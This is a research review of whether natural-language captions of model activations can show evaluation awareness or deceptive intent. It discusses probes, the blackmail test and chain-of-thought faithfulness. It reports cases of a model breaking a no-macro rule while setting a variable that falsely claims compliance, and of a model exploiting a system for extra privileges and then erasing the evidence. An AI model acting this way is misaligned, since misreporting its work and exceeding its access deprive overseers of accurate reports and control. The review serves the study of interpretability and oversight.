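The suspicion could also come from the captioning model itself. It starts as a copy of a Claude model, and Claude models often recognise staged scenarios. If the activation represents an engineer, an affair and a threatened shutdown, the captioning model could infer from these that the scenario is a test. A more realistic prompt would give it less evidence of a test, so this explanation also predicts the same results.

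### Separating format from belief

Researchers have used probes to try to separate a prompt's format from its purpose. A typical study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), contrasts 200 real chat prompts with 200 questions from two benchmarks and finds that probes can tell them apart in all six models it tests. A random probe, used as a control, did not separate them, and the study takes this as a sign that the difference is specific to evaluation awareness. But a random probe would also fail to detect format, so the control doesn't rule out that the other probes are detecting format.

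Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose separately. The deployment prompts were real requests to a chatbot, either as users wrote them or rewritten as benchmark questions. The evaluation prompts were either benchmark questions or opening lines from a dataset for testing dialogue reasoning, which read like casual conversation. Devbunova trained one probe only on the usual contrast, benchmark questions against casual requests, and another on all four kinds of prompt. The figures are the percentages that each probe classified as evaluation, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B:

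| Prompt | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual line from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real request as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect on the probe, so it wasn't detecting formality.

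It is less certain what the other probe detects, although it appears to succeed. Nothing in the opening line of a dialogue indicates that the model is being tested, so the probe may have learned the style of that dataset along with the style of the benchmarks. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests as evaluation, even though researchers wrote those prompts for safety tests.

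In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test whether open models could themselves identify which prompts were evaluations. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. One version of Gemma fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, because it labelled nearly everything in benchmark format an evaluation.

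But Nayan and colleagues also found evidence of something beyond format. Paraphrasing the prompts in a separate set of questions lowered Gemma's own accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, while a probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98. This rules out dependence on exact wording, but the probe could still be using the subject matter, which a paraphrase keeps. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along an evaluation direction at three layers also changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random vectors had no such effect. Llama became safer when steered towards "deployment" and riskier when steered towards "evaluation", though one would expect the opposite from a model that behaves better when it suspects a test.

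Their measures of evaluation awareness were also mostly unrelated across models, with only one of 15 correlations significant. "The model is aware that it is being evaluated" may therefore be several claims that need separate tests.

Nobody has reported a comparable experiment with captions, and copying Devbunova's design wouldn't be enough. A model has to judge from cues, so an exam layout might be what leads it to believe that it is being tested. A state that follows the layout could then be a belief based on the layout. To distinguish the explanations, researchers would need prompts on which only one of them predicts that captions will mention a test:

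| Prompt | Explanation that predicts a mention of a test |
|---|---|
| An exam-style question from a student who convincingly asks for help with homework | The state represents benchmark format |
| The blackmail plot, as an outline for a user's novel | The state represents an artificial scenario |
| A casual request for help with designing a benchmark | The state represents testing as a topic |
| An ordinary request signed with a name that Claude has learned belongs to a tester | The state represents a belief about being tested |

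The two Claude Code transcripts already suggest that the topic of testing can produce captions that describe Claude as aware of being tested. For the signed request, researchers would have to train Claude on documents about the tester, then use a captioning model that had not been trained on them. Even then, Claude might only associate the name with the word "tester". A belief should also change how Claude behaves on requests unrelated to testers, so researchers would need to measure that behavior too.

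### Captions about deceiving a grader

Claims about intentions have the same problem. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and defined a variable at the top of its script indicating that no macro had been used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report captions that describe the model reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a trick to mislead the grader. Anthropic's announcement of the method says NLAs "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection, while the paper says the captions "suggest" such reasoning.

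Bazzani and Mossing report a similar case, in which an early version of the same model devised an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer system, then removed the evidence. Captions described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

The false variable is visible in the script, and an intent to mislead a grader is a natural explanation for it, so a captioning model could infer that intent from the script alone. Claude might instead have written the variable while it still meant to follow the instruction. Captions that described a trick before Claude had written any macro would be much better evidence of a plan than captions that described one afterwards.

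The same wording can also support different conclusions. With the rigged tool, the researchers interpreted captions that mentioned deception as showing only that Claude had detected a discrepancy. In Bazzani and Mossing's test of made-up results, the judge looked for phrases suggesting that Qwen knew it was being untruthful, such as "mock license records". But an activation that represented the records as fake-looking could produce this phrase without representing any intention to mislead.

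These questions now affect published safety assessments. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) that rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded are "significant, and not always verbalized".

### Whether a captioning model would be honest

An alternative to captioning is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA for two reasons: the model could use the whole transcript to work out an answer it hadn't reached at the time, and a deceptive model might lie. Training rewards the captioning model for encoding the activation comprehensively, so they think it may report honestly even when the target model would not.

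The guessing-game models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues captioned provide some support, as does *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which applied NLAs to twelve similar models. Captions from NLAs trained only on the original models contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, although the captioned models had learned to withhold it.

These results show that captions can sometimes reveal content that the target withholds from its output. However, they don't show that captions describe the target's motives correctly, because a single word with a known answer is a much easier case than an intention.

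The argument also assumes that the captioning model's score drops substantially when a caption leaves something out. Omitting a single claim usually lowers the score very little, and an intention to deceive might account for so little of the activation's variance that a caption could omit it and score about as well.

The omission could be systematic, because the captioning model starts as a copy of the target. If the target has learned to hide a goal, the copy begins with the same tendency, and reconstruction training would remove that tendency only to the extent that mentioning the goal improved the score. There is no evidence that this has happened in an NLA, but an auditor would most need accurate captions if it did. An NLA made for an earlier, trusted version of the target would reduce the risk, as in the reward-model audit.

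Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that honesty doesn't guarantee accuracy. A captioning model with no incentive to deceive may still be wrong about what a state does. The NLA that Zhang and Turner started on false summaries had no such incentive, yet nearly all of its claims were implausible.

### What people can report about themselves

Šekrst and Geld draw on a long history of psychological research into sincere but mistaken reports. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When people explain a decision, they may rely on the context and on general beliefs about how such decisions are made.

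In a 2005 experiment on what is now called choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, then asked participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those given when the photographs weren't swapped.

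Using a brain-computer interface, Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) found that people's reports about a decision drew on both internal evidence and outside feedback, and that misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. A caption may similarly mix what the activation contains with what usually goes with it.

Ericsson and Simon distinguished reports of information that a person was attending to during a task from explanations that require further inference, such as why the person made a particular choice. By analogy, the caption "a safety test" might be a report of content in the activation, while "Claude refused because it suspected a test" is an explanation. A captioning model could be good at reports but bad at explanations.

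In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a language model had to predict whether editing a prompt would change another model's behaviour. It did no better with NLA captions or other activation-based tools than with the transcript alone. The captions usually mentioned both the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Readers therefore have to supply most of the causal explanation. For example, if a caption mentions a test and the model refuses to blackmail Kyle, a reader might infer that the model refused because it believed it was being tested.

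The comparison with people fails in several respects. A captioning model reads a stored vector afterwards and takes no part in the decision, unlike a person who thinks aloud while doing a task. Ericsson and Simon's distinction depends on what a person attended to, and it isn't clear which contents of an activation would count as attended to. People also have a record of being right about many of their own states, which is why others usually accept their word about how food tastes, but a captioning model has no such record for claims about beliefs.

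Some differences between captions and human self-reports favour captions. A review of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues (2011) found that asking people to explain their thinking was associated with changes in how well they did the task. Captioning a stored activation can't change the run that produced it. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups. Researchers can avoid that problem with a language model by running the same model on the same prompt with and without the suspected influence.

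### Written reasoning as a precedent

The closest precedent in language models is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. This reasoning often improves the answer and reads like an account of how the model reached it. But as Šekrst and Geld recount, Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that models often gave the same answer after researchers cut the reasoning short or added errors to it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models can follow a biased hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning.

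Šekrst and Geld argue that training can reward chains of thought and captions even if they don't describe the model accurately. It can reward a chain of thought for leading to the right answer, and a caption for allowing a good reconstruction of the activations.

However, a model reads its own chain of thought as it continues, so even an incomplete one can help produce the answer. Captions cannot play this role because the target never reads them, but they may include things that the model left out of its written reasoning. In the blackmail test, the chain of thought and the caption each sometimes showed a suspicion that the other did not, so an auditor has reason to read both.

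### Conditions for using captions as evidence

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for treating a caption as evidence about a model. *Independence* requires a check that could refute the claim and that the captioning model could not have learned to satisfy during training. *Reference* requires the claim to be about the state it describes, not merely caused by it. *Stakes* requires more testing when acting on a false claim would do more harm.

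The evaluation-awareness study partly meets the independence condition, because NLA training didn't involve realism edits or steering towards awareness, and the rates could have moved opposite to the prediction. But a check has to be specific to the claim in question as well as independent of the caption. These checks could refute only the claim that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They couldn't show that the state represents format rather than being a belief.

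The reference condition is harder to apply because the activation is only one cause of its caption, along with the fixed prompt, the warm-start summaries and the penalty on changes of style. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting identifying claims and role claims in separate fields, so that a good reconstruction score isn't taken as evidence for the whole caption.

Some captions don't divide neatly into description and attribution. "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" describes the scenario, which researchers did construct, and also attributes a feeling to Claude. Separate fields would show which part lacks support, but they wouldn't supply that support. Šekrst and Geld rely on an independent check for that, so the reference condition establishes less by itself than its name suggests.

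The stakes condition calls for reporting the rate of false checkable claims as a lower bound on the prior probability that an uncheckable claim is false. Reporting the rate is sensible, but calling it a lower bound goes too far. The argument for it is that claims about processing are harder to verify, but that doesn't make them false more often. The rate also depends heavily on how specific the claims are, and it's unclear whether "Claude suspects a test" should count as a theme or a detail.

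Low stakes can also justify acting on an untested caption. If captions suggest that an evaluation looks like a test, developers can make its prompts more realistic with little effort, which is reasonable whether Claude has a suspicion or only represents the format. But concluding that Claude declined to blackmail Kyle only because it thought someone was watching could change a decision about releasing the model, so it requires evidence that the suspicion existed and that it affected the choice.

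That evidence is scarce for a reason central to Šekrst and Geld's criticism. Researchers can check a caption about ordinary behaviour by steering, tracing features or searching the training data. But they cannot observe whether a model believes it is being evaluated, and they know the right answer about hidden goals only in models where researchers planted the goal. The advice to treat captions as hypotheses and verify them by other means is therefore hardest to follow in the cases that motivated the method.

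This is largely right, but their conclusion that in these cases "there is no way to verify the description" goes too far. People can't observe one another's beliefs either, but they test claims about those beliefs by checking their consequences in many situations. Testing the method on planted examples can also show how far to trust it. Devbunova mentions a model that Hua and colleagues trained to behave differently during evaluations. They found a direction in the model whose removal suppressed this behaviour. Captioning the model with and without that direction would show whether captions mention a test when a state that controls the behaviour is present, and stop mentioning it when that state is gone. Even a clear success would leave some doubt about the captions from the blackmail test, because a production model might represent a suspicion quite differently.
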